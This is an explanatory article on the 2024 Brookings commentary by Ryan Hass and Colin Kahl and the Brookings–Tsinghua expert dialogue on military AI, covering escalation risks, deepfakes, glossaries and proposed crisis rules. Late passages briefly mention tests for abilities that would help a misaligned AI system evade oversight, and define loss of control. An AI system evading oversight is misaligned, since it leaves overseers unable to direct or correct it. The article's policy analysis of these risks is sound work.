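# Hass and Kahl's 2024 agenda for US–China talks on AI

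## Who wrote the paper, and what talks lay behind it?

*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* is a commentary of about 1,100 words by Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, published on 5 April 2024 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It covers the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in national security, especially in weapons, and how the United States and China might keep that use from accidentally starting a conflict. Hass and Kahl report what American and Chinese experts had agreed on in private meetings since 2019, and suggest topics for official talks on AI between the two governments, the first of which were about to take place.

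The same day, Hass explained the paper's purpose in a thread on X, which the blog Afternoon Tea For You (2024) copied in *X posts about the U.S.-China track II dialogue on AI*. He and Kahl wanted to support the planning of the official talks, so they distilled a few points of consensus and added a few ideas for the agenda. The paper is closer to a briefing note than to research. It names dangers, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and faked videos of politicians, but does not develop any of them into a scenario.

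Both men had held the same kind of job as their intended readers. Hass was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia from 2013 to 2017 on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. According to his Brookings profile, he advised President Obama on China and travelled with the president's delegation to Beijing in 2014. Before joining the council's staff, he was a political officer at the American embassy in Beijing.

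Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy, the defense secretary's principal adviser on policy, from April 2021 to July 2023. According to his Brookings profile, he oversaw the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which focused the Pentagon on China as its "pacing challenge", the rival against which it measures its own forces. He had also been Joe Biden's national security adviser when Biden was vice-president. He left the Pentagon about nine months before the commentary came out. The talks that he and Hass described depended on the fact that neither of them could commit the American government to anything.

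### Talks that governments can disown

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks between experts, retired officials and other private citizens. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines Track II strictly, as dialogue with no government participation. It uses a separate label, Track 1.5, for meetings where serving officials talk with outside experts in a personal capacity.

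Governments value talks that bind nobody mainly because they have "total deniability", R. David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the Brookings talks, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Experts can try out an idea and see how the other side reacts, and each government can then adopt it, take part of it or walk away. If a serving diplomat floats the same idea, it looks like an offer. Edelman's other reason was that officials do not have time to sit through a hundred hours of discussion on one technical subject.

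The channel was used in November 2023, for example, when half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing, a week before President Biden was to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The Wire China (2024) reported that White House and Pentagon officials had asked the Americans to sound out their hosts. No serving official would have been rebuffed if the answers had been discouraging.

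Another, more ambitious theory of what such talks can do starts from the security dilemma, in which one state arms because it feels unsafe, a rival takes this as preparation for attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe although neither meant harm. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet officials apparently suspected a trick. They took the defensive research that continued at Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory, as evidence of a hidden offensive programme, and expanded their own into the largest in history. On this theory, more contact between the two countries' experts might have corrected the mistake.

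Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, presents this as a way Track II could work, not as proof that it does. It also has a stake in whether Track II works, having made or advised on a $100,000 grant to the Brookings dialogue.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

The private meetings behind the April 2024 paper belong to a single series that Brookings runs with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Several of the people involved described the series' early history at a public Brookings webinar in January 2025, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*.

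Chris Meserole, then a researcher at Brookings, helped start the talks. He recalled that in about 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had persuaded many that the technology was moving faster than anyone had expected. Trust between Washington and Beijing was low, and they hardly discussed the subject. Meserole and his colleagues feared that each side would build up its military AI without knowing what the other intended, and that this would lead to an accidental conflict. They began with only two countries because they believed the useful rules on nuclear proliferation had first emerged between the superpowers and then spread to others.

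Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave the Chinese account of how the dialogue began. In July 2019 Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference, with a special session on AI. Afterwards people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for it, traced the origin to an earlier conversation he had had with an unnamed senior leader, which is compatible with Xiao's account.

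Fu led the Chinese side. Her counterpart was John Allen, the president of Brookings and a retired US Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan. Project leads under them ran the sessions. Hass was in this role for the Americans by October 2021, when his Chinese counterpart, according to CISS, was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the Chinese armed forces. Kahl joined later. He spoke at the eighth round, in Milan on 29 September 2023, two months after leaving the Pentagon, and later headed the American delegation.

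The money came mainly from two private foundations, Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank that publishes the magazine *Noema*. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute, explained the sponsors' reasoning in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. He did not expect the conflict between the two countries to fade, but he thought both had an interest in avoiding a catastrophe set off by machines and could work together for that limited purpose as "a partnership of rivals".

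The talks were less unofficial than the textbook definition suggests, particularly on the Chinese side. Scholars told the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, that Chinese universities and think tanks must now get central government approval for such dialogues. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, wrote that the organisers had invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. (This Zhu is Zhu Rongsheng, a CISS fellow, not the project lead.) CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) lists two retired senior colonels among the Chinese participants, as well as "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

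Such talks can still be worthwhile. Founders Pledge argues that talks with no route to decision-makers achieve little, and that the effective ones are Track 1.5 in practice, whatever their organisers call them. But an agreed sentence may carry different weight on the two sides. A retired American official can endorse something the sitting administration dislikes, while a Chinese participant whose institution needed permission to attend probably has less freedom to do so.

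### Meeting in private

The organisers told the public very little for the first fourteen months. CISS posted short notices after the second and third rounds, but the teams kept their discussions and findings confidential until December 2020. Hass and Kahl say the discretion was partly meant to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal directly with each other on such sensitive questions. Meserole said the participants were under less pressure and spoke more freely because no publication was planned.

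He considered the dinners nearly as important, because people who had eaten together and talked between sessions found it easier to disagree during the sessions. The organisers of other dialogues told Founders Pledge the same thing, and added that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak candidly only outside them.

The teams also exchanged memos before the early rounds. Meserole thought the most valuable were those in which each side described how it believed AI systems fail. He reasoned that if American planners believe their Chinese counterparts do not understand how unreliable these systems are, they will expect China to field them early and without safeguards, and will feel pressure to skip safeguards themselves to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side knows about the failures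 removes one argument for rushing. But it cannot show what that side's armed forces will do, and the memos' writers were not responsible for buying weapons.

Hass and Kahl say that the teams met regularly "in neutral countries", which is true of only some of the rounds. The first was in Beijing. The second was in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence officials and experts. Some of the Chinese scholars were already joining by video, according to a notice Huang (2020) wrote for CISS. After the pandemic closed the borders, the third to sixth rounds took place online, between October 2020 and April 2022. Meserole considered it lucky that the two teams had met in person before they had to meet online.

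The third round also fell about a week before the American presidential election, according to the dates CISS (2020) gave at the time. The fourth came in April 2021, three months after Biden had replaced Donald Trump. The series continued despite the change of president, partly because the talks were unofficial and no American participant lost a seat when the administration ended. But The Wire China reported that Track II contacts between the two countries generally declined during the Trump years and the pandemic, and revived only afterwards.

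Fu and Allen first wrote publicly about the talks on 17 December 2020, in a pair of essays in *Noema* titled *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Allen listed what the teams had been discussing: whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how to keep force proportionate and under human oversight, whether to restrict the data used to train such weapons, and what role the two countries should play in setting international rules. Fu thought a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons was unachievable and the militarisation of AI "all but inevitable", so she preferred to apply existing international law to the new weapons.

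Allen argued for acting early by drawing a comparison with cybersecurity. Governments had begun to argue seriously about rules for cyberspace only after they had built the networks and learned to exploit them. Most AI-enabled weapons were still immature in 2020, and armed forces are less willing to give up a capability once they have paid for it and written it into their plans.

Allen also reported that both teams agreed AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. He cautioned that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments. Hass and Kahl repeated both principles in almost the same words in April 2024, so some of the consensus they reported was more than three years old.

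That fits the less cheerful account of the talks from Beijing. Hass and Kahl wrote of "sustained productive engagements". In the same month, Xiao and Zhu wrote that discussions had "progressed haltingly" as mistrust between the two countries grew, although the teams had still held two rounds a year. There were nine rounds between October 2019 and February 2024, which matches that pace. At the webinar, Xiao added that new American sanctions had made the meetings harder each time.

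### The opening for official talks

The prospect of official talks came from a summit on 15 November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House's readout (2023) had one sentence on AI, in which the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between their governments. Xinhua (2023), the Chinese state news agency, reported an agreement to establish government talks on AI but did not mention what they would cover. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), another Washington think tank, called the result modest and pointed out that the form and topics of the discussions were still unclear.

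It is difficult to establish whether the private dialogue helped bring this about. Hass and Kahl claim only that it was kept discreet partly to prepare the way. A channel designed so that governments can disown it will leave little evidence of its influence, which suits the participants but makes their work hard to judge.

In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi in Bangkok. They agreed to hold the first official AI talks that spring, as CISS researchers Sun and Liu noted in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024). That gave outsiders a few months to try to shape the agenda. Hass had already published *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* with Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, on 10 January. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met again in Munich on 18 February. The April commentary followed, and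 CISS released its own interim report in parallel.

By then Hass and Kahl expected the governments to meet "in the coming weeks". Xiao and Zhu, whose article appeared on 28 April, doubted that the meeting would get far on military AI, which had taken up most of their own dialogue. They thought general questions of AI governance might reach the official agenda more easily, because the two governments trusted each other so little and an American presidential election was due in November.

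## What did Hass and Kahl want the two governments to discuss?

Hass and Kahl put military AI, the subject Xiao and Zhu were doubtful about, at the top of their list. They also proposed talks on AI-aided attacks on essential services, the use of AI to help make pathogens, and faked video in politics. They began by setting down what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on, which gave officials some evidence that agreement was possible.

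### What the experts had agreed

The Brookings commentary repeats the teams' agreement that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular "the principles of distinction and proportionality". Under the law of war, distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers and military equipment from civilians and their property, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A program that recognises vehicles in camera images may help with distinction, if it can reliably tell an army lorry from a school bus. Proportionality is harder to automate, because it means weighing lives against an advantage that depends on the rest of the battle.

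Both rules are much older than AI, so it was probably easy for the two teams to agree that they still apply. The teams' other principle from 2020 was "appropriate human oversight or control" of such weapons. That wording doesn't specify how much human involvement is appropriate, or whether a person must approve every shot (control) or only watch the weapon and be able to stop it (oversight). The two governments also define autonomous weapons systems differently.

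The most specific agreement was that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But this covers only the last step. Leaders base that decision on warnings, intelligence and options that their staff have prepared, and AI may shape all of these. Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on the Chinese team, makes this point in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). He writes that the difficulty goes beyond "controlling the button" because armed forces are embedding AI at many points in the systems around it.

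Finally, the teams had concluded that they needed a glossary. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed its first six entries, which were weapons system, unmanned system, autonomous weapons system, the difference between autonomy and automation, lethality, and human–machine interaction. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than seeking a shared definition of each term, so that readers could see where the same word meant different things.

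### Military AI and unintended escalation

Hass and Kahl wanted officials to discuss how to avoid "unintended military escalation" by keeping AI-enabled systems under human oversight and within the law. They gave the topic one sentence and did not explain how a machine fault would lead to fighting. Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had explained most of this a few days earlier in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report on uncrewed ships and aircraft.

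In an invented case based on his argument, an uncrewed patrol boat from one navy is operating near a frigate from the other in the Taiwan Strait. The boat's software has never processed this combination of rough sea and radar reflections. It wrongly classifies the frigate's turn as the start of an attack, and the boat fires, though nobody gave an order.

The frigate's captain sees a shot from the other navy and has to guess why it was fired. Outsiders cannot readily check whether a vessel is running on its own software or under remote control, so the captain cannot tell a malfunction from a decision. Chinese officers would probably think the incident had happened in their waters, and American officers that it had happened in international waters. Each side would therefore already believe the other was acting improperly, which makes a hostile reading more likely. The two sides would have to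 explain themselves over military communication links that, in Shugart's view, Beijing treats as a reward for good American behaviour, which makes the links least dependable when relations are worst.

Waiting is dangerous because in naval warfare with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, and Shugart expects each side's armed forces to try to paralyse the other's command early. A commander who suspects that an attack has begun therefore has a reason to strike before confirming it. AI may make this worse by speeding up decisions and leaving less time to check. The other side will then be right to see the commander's strike as a deliberate attack.

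*Unintended* covers two kinds of escalation here. The boat's shot is accidental escalation. If the other navy replied with a strike it thought was limited, but hit something the first government considered off limits, that would be inadvertent escalation, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines as an intentional act that unknowingly crosses an adversary's red line. Hass and Kahl's remedy, human oversight, works better on the accident. It might have prevented the boat's shot, but people ordered the reply after misreading what had happened. They needed a quick and believable explanation. CNAS (2021) had already suggested confidence-building measures for this purpose, such as notifications about AI-enabled systems. Hass and Kahl mentioned such measures only as something talks might help identify.

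The historical record on accidental escalation is fairly reassuring. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation, and Shugart accepts that few major wars have started this way. Perhaps his best example of a partly inadvertent war is the one that followed the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964, when bad weather and false radar returns convinced American forces that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. The United States went on to fight North Vietnam directly. But Shugart adds that the American defense secretary wanted deeper involvement and appears to have lied to Congress to get it, so the false radar returns were not the only cause.

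Shugart still thinks the danger between China and the United States is higher than the record suggests, because of the rewards for striking first. Meserole, one of the founders of the Brookings talks, said in a 2023 conversation cited in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that if a rival mistook an AI accident for aggression, the situation would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate. Both judgements concern a kind of crisis that nobody has much experience with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that AI's effect on stability may change as people learn more about these systems.

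Kahl also addressed nuclear risk in CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which he co-wrote. *Averting AI Armageddon* argues that the risk depends on the role of humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Of these factors, the 2024 commentary discusses only the role of humans.

### Infrastructure and pathogens

Hass and Kahl's next subject was "areas of mutual vulnerability", meaning harms to which both countries are exposed. They listed AI-aided cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids and air traffic control. AI can help an attacker find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. They also listed the development and release of dangerous pathogens. As Xiao puts it in the 2026 essays, AI could give small groups, or even individuals, abilities that only advanced state laboratories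 used to have.

Hass and Kahl do not identify the attacker, but the two governments would need quite different agreements depending on who it was. Against criminals or terrorists, they are on the same side and could exchange warnings or compare how they test AI models for dangerous abilities. CISS considered this case in its own paper, which refers to misuse by "non-state actors such as hackers and terrorists". If the attacker is the other government, each would have to promise not to attack the other's hospitals and power stations, and would need a way to tell who had broken the promise.

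The cases can also overlap. Xiao warns that amid deep mistrust, a government could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. A criminal gang that shut down a power grid during a crisis over Taiwan might therefore set off the same sequence of events as the patrol boat. Pathogens are in one way easier to discuss, because an epidemic would probably reach both countries whoever started it.

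### Synthetic media in politics

Hass and Kahl were more detailed on synthetic media, meaning video, sound or images that AI has made or altered. They asked how the governments could establish the origin and intention of a deepfake, how they should have AI output labelled, what limits should apply to state behaviour, and what channels they should use to clarify intentions. They were concerned with fakes that "interfere in elections or undermine public confidence in leaders". China holds no competitive national elections, but Beijing has a stake in preventing fakes that undermine confidence in its leaders.

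In another invented case, a video spreads a week before an American presidential election. It appears to show one candidate promising a Chinese diplomat an end to arms sales to Taiwan, but the meeting never took place. Investigators trace the earliest copy to an account registered in Guangzhou, in southern China.

The Americans can learn little from that about who runs the account, and even less about why. It might belong to a Chinese intelligence agency, to someone who makes money from clicks, or to a third government that would like Americans to blame China. The Chinese authorities could probably find out more, but they would have to be willing to investigate, and the US government would have to believe what they reported.

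Labelling would help if the video's maker had used a product that adds a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. Platforms could then mark the clip as artificial within minutes. But a forger would prefer a tool that adds no watermark, so the lack of one doesn't show that a video is real. In their January roadmap for Brookings, Webster and Hass pointed out that such systems will have limited effect if countries adopt them one at a time, and suggested that American and Chinese experts work on making their countries' systems compatible.

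If a Chinese agency did make the video, a rule against it would have to distinguish it from things governments already do, such as paying for broadcasts aimed at foreign audiences. Inventing a candidate's words is an easy case, but a genuine clip that is misleadingly edited and spread by thousands of fake accounts is harder. The commentary does not propose where to draw the line.

The channel for clarification would have to work within hours, because the vote is a week away. Someone in Washington would need to know whom to call in Beijing, and the official there would need the authority to answer. But a guilty government would issue the same denial as an innocent one, so the channel would be much more useful if the caller could also get evidence through it, such as the account's registration records.

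Hass and Kahl thought the governments should learn from cybersecurity and set guidelines early. But at the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, said governments had spent a great deal of time on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, then accused one another of breaking them because they lacked the technology to verify compliance. An early rule on deepfakes could lead to similar accusations.

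### Omissions and rival agendas

At least four other agendas for the official talks were in circulation by May 2024. Compared with them, the commentary's most obvious gap is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Hass had argued in the roadmap that the talks should leave these out because Washington would not bargain over them, so raising them would only produce a "ritual airing of grievances". He and Webster wanted to leave out American complaints about Chinese surveillance for the same reason. By contrast, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua included avoiding the misuse of export controls among the areas open to cooperation in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, published in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs* on 1 January 2024. The CNAS plan, *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), published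 in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, took a middle course. It treated some complaining as unavoidable and advised delegates to get through it quickly.

Hass and Kahl also leave out loss of control, the danger that people might be unable to stop an advanced AI system from acting against their wishes. The closest they come is a phrase about "shared risks emanating from advanced AI systems". *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on what unofficial dialogues could safely discuss, lists Hass and Kahl's commentary among the proposals for the official talks. The brief's own suggestions include "red lines" that no developer should cross, and tests for abilities that would help a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, to evade oversight. Hass and Kahl may have judged that the Chinese side had little interest in discussing loss of control. Wang and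 Zhu thought talk of human extinction sounded a little like science fiction, and Hass said at the 2025 webinar that his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical than the Americans about whether human-level AI would arrive at all.

The commentary doesn't cover verification, which is a more serious weakness because its main demand, human control, is so hard to verify. Shugart advised negotiators to stick to what the other side can observe, such as a drone's position, markings and radio broadcasts, but human control depends on software and on orders that outsiders never see. He also noted that China tends to regard trust as a precondition for inspections, while Western governments hope inspections will create it.

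Hass and Kahl also don't say which officials should attend. Diplomats can exchange principles about human control, but they could hardly write a rule for what two navies should do when a drone stops responding to its operators. The CNAS blueprint proposed such a rule and said delegations would need enough technically skilled members to write testing standards themselves. It also called for each government to go beyond restating the principle of human control over nuclear launches and explain how it would put that principle into practice.

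Webster and Hass's roadmap had covered some of the same topics three months earlier. They called for common expectations about how rigorously armed forces test AI before fielding it, and suggested that an understanding on human control of nuclear launches could be an early success. They also proposed standards for sharing sensitive data so that the two countries could work together on climate and disease. Hass and Kahl's April agenda dropped the data-sharing idea and added infrastructure, pathogens and limits on state-made deepfakes.

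The Tsinghua paper, dated 6 April, describes the same dialogue with a different emphasis. CISS stressed the unpredictability of systems that learn, bias in algorithms, and misuse by non-state actors. It also announced a working group that would use scenarios to develop rules for AI weapons and mechanisms for crisis control. The paper does not mention faked video or nuclear weapons, so it omits the most specific agreement that Hass and Kahl reported. The Chinese experts may have agreed but preferred to leave nuclear statements to their government. Wang and Zhu had noticed similar caution in Washington, which dropped an earlier passage on human control of nuclear launches from the revised declaration on military AI it published in November 2023. They concluded that the subject was too sensitive, and compliance too hard to inspect, for quick agreement, and they saw more room for common ground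 outside traditional security.

Hass and Kahl wrote that the United States had "a notable lead over China" in AI for national security, but did not say how large it was or how they had measured it. American officials still make similar claims. In May 2026, Semafor quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling his country "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI, though he was talking about AI in general. A country could lead in general-purpose models without leading in military AI, which also depends on sensors, secret data, weapons and training.

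### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Hass and Kahl chose their subjects from experience and gave no evidence that the two governments saw the same dangers. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024, the month the commentary appeared, they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These were laws, standards, policy papers and company reports, along with a few draft laws by Chinese scholars. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

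Strong overlap was rare. The only risks with strong overlap were unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works, and the only risk with weak overlap was privacy. Among methods of governance, the two countries agreed strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, scholars and others.

| Topic in the commentary | What Siddiqui and colleagues found |
|---|---|
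| Military AI and escalation | No category for it |
| AI-aided cyberattacks | Some common ground |
| AI help with pathogens | Fairly strong overlap on biological and chemical risks, with different framing |
| Labelling of AI output | Significant overlap |
| AI as a tool of mass persuasion | Widespread concern in the United States, limited recognition in China |

The study is therefore of little help on the commentary's main subject. The details on pathogens are less encouraging than the grade. A 2024 Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. A Chinese state-linked institute did test models on hazardous chemicals, but it treated them as a category of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much a model adds to what a would-be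 weapon-maker could already find on the internet. Officials from the two countries could agree that the danger was serious and still test for different things.

Documents from both countries warn that AI could produce malicious code for cyberattacks. The American documents also express fear of strengthening "countries of concern", which include China.

Siddiqui and colleagues warn that talks would not necessarily be most valuable where the two sides agree. Their evidence on the American side also relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. They still recommend that the official dialogue concentrate on testing models for abilities that affect national security and on keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors. They would leave labelling largely to industry, either by bringing Chinese companies into the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an association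 of companies that works on tracing the origin of digital content, or by opening a separate track with the Chinese companies. Companies could make their watermarks compatible this way, but they could not settle what a state may do with a faked video or whom Washington should call when one appears.

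## What have the unofficial talks worked out about military AI?

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published two parallel glossaries, which first appeared in August 2024, and a set of essays from late 2025 on how to keep an AI accident from turning into a war. These results are preliminary, and the teams have not published a rule for military AI that both governments could sign.

### Why there are two glossaries

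The teams originally wanted a joint glossary. In September 2023 their working group on terminology went through 25 entries that both sides had proposed, and CISS (2023) announced that the experts would settle the glossary's principles and release it. They had a precedent, which Xiao Qian described at Brookings's January 2025 webinar. The five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

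The Chinese experts put forward 64 terms and the Americans 42, according to CISS's interim report. When the teams discussed the first six in Munich in February 2024, they compared their governments' published definitions instead of negotiating new ones. Hass and Kahl's reason was that a shared definition would have been a lowest common denominator. Two teams that disagree about whether a supervised gun is autonomous could agree on "a weapon with significant autonomy" and still mean different things by it. A Chinese reader of a definition copied from a Pentagon directive at least learns which weapons American officers have in mind.

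Neither team had the authority to change its government's vocabulary. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, said at the webinar that when relations made substantive talks difficult, the experts could still discuss what words meant and learn from this where their views of the risks differed.

The two sides worked through 23 terms at the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024. Brookings published the American list on 30 August as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which draws on government documents where possible and includes a warning that none of its definitions is official. The Chinese team published its own list as CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the two sides had still not finalised a mutually agreed glossary. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, overstated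 the result by calling it a "common glossary" at the webinar, as did China Daily by calling it "shared".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The American team took its definition of an autonomous weapons system from the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. The definition covers any system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", even if an operator is watching and could stop it. The directive doesn't forbid such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

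The Chinese team offered no equivalent sentence. It quoted a working paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- it carries enough force to kill;
- nobody can intervene at any point in the mission;
- nobody can end the mission once it has begun;
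- it kills regardless of the conditions or the target;
- it learns by itself, in ways that go beyond what people predicted.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, lets people intervene at any time and complies with the law of war. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. On that reading, the two approaches would sort four invented weapons like this:

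| Weapon | American definition | Chinese categories |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that flies itself, but whose operator chooses every target | Not autonomous | No humanitarian concern, because the autonomy is only in the flying |
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while an officer watches and can switch it off | Autonomous | Acceptable |
| A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds, with no means of recall | Autonomous | Neither: it picks its targets and doesn't learn, but nobody can intervene |
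| A machine that attacks whoever it meets, cannot be stopped and changes its behaviour as it learns | Autonomous | Unacceptable |

The radar-hunting drone is the difficult case because armed forces have good reason to want one. An enemy can jam the radio link that a recallable drone needs. Under the American directive, a commander could argue that choosing the area and launching the drone was an appropriate use of human judgment. The drone falls between the two categories in the Chinese paper.

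A ban on the Chinese definition would barely constrain armed forces. A weapon that attacks whoever it meets already breaks the rule of distinction, and few commanders would want a weapon they could never switch off. China can therefore support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons while developing most of the weapons that Americans call autonomous. The working paper's reason for a narrow category is that general prohibitions might undermine countries' legitimate defence.

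The entries on "meaningful human control" differ too. The American team took its definition from the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires that people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that there be proper testing and training. The Chinese team noted that the phrase "is not an official military term" and gave its own understanding, in which people confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before the strike.

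The ship's gun fails that standard because nobody approves each shot, yet it fits China's acceptable category. It would probably pass the American test, because the officer made an informed decision when switching it on. So if both governments endorsed human control of weapons, American officials might mean that a commander had decided to use the weapon, while Chinese officials might mean that somebody had confirmed the strike, or only that somebody could have stopped it.

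### Crisis exercises and loss of control

The teams have also practiced responding to accidents. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, told the webinar that she began with simple hypothetical cases to get people away from their scripts. The two sides took turns writing the cases, and she found that each side's choices showed what it feared most. When the teams could meet in person, she had Americans and Chinese work together on an AI mistake that was escalating a conventional conflict.

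Schneider wrote her scenarios so that players could not tell whose machine had failed. That helps them talk frankly about a danger they share, but leaves out the suspicion that would make a real accident hard to contain. CISS announced in April 2024 that the teams would publish their work on scenarios, but its 2026 summary of the dialogue's output mentions only project reports and terminology.

The talks have meanwhile widened in scope. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American additions included "catastrophic risk", meaning an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population or immediately put half of its infrastructure or habitable land out of use.

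Loss of control, which Hass and Kahl left off their 2024 agenda, became a main topic of the unofficial talks. The thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, covered it along with threats from non-state actors and the use of AI around nuclear weapons (CISS, 2025). At the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 members also discussed biological security and how to align AI systems (CISS, 2026).

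The two sides also define loss of control differently. For the Americans, it means that people are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI, so he wrote one, which also covers any system that "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives". If a drone flies to the wrong place but its operator can still shut it down, that is a loss of control only under the Chinese definition. To use an incident channel for "loss of control", the two countries would need to agree on which definition determines when to send a message.

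### Proposals from the two delegations

In a group of linked essays, members of both teams set out what they would like governments to do. CISS posted Xiao's contribution on 18 November 2025, two days after the Dubai round. Their starting point is a four-phase model of a crisis from Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. A crisis begins with a technical failure or with a government's provocative use of an AI-enabled system. The system acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds, perhaps with AI-enabled systems of its own that can also fail.

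Governments can't guard against every cause of an AI-powered military crisis, so Sisson asked how they might rank the causes. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of such a crisis. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee for each kind of system, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sisson saw no basis for trusting one method over another. In reply, Sun Chenghao of CISS preferred to start with mature systems while watching newer ones.

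Kahl was more interested in what the two countries could do despite being unable to inspect each other's weapons. From the outside, a drone that runs AI software looks much like one that doesn't, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart might expose military secrets. He suggested that the two governments:

- draw up a common classification of failures and incidents;
- exchange their testing principles and procedures, without sharing code;
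- notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems;
- agree on how to communicate when such a system does something unintended;
- promise not to fake each other's official communications, and agree on ways to verify a voice or a text;
- require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between their forces;
- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

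The rule for routine encounters would do the most to remove the ambiguity about human control. It would have forbidden the hypothetical patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait from firing. But it would also stop a ship's gun from shooting down a missile until someone gave permission, which a navy may consider too slow. Neither side could confirm that the other was obeying the rule until a weapon was fired.

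Sun asked for more than Kahl did, including advance notice of deployments as well as exercises, reports after operations, and eventually binding law. He thought nuclear command and the identification of human targets needed a person "in the loop", who approves each action, or at least "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. He thought reconnaissance and logistics could gradually do without either. He also warned that in many systems the human supervisor's role is a formality, so governments should have to show that the control is real.

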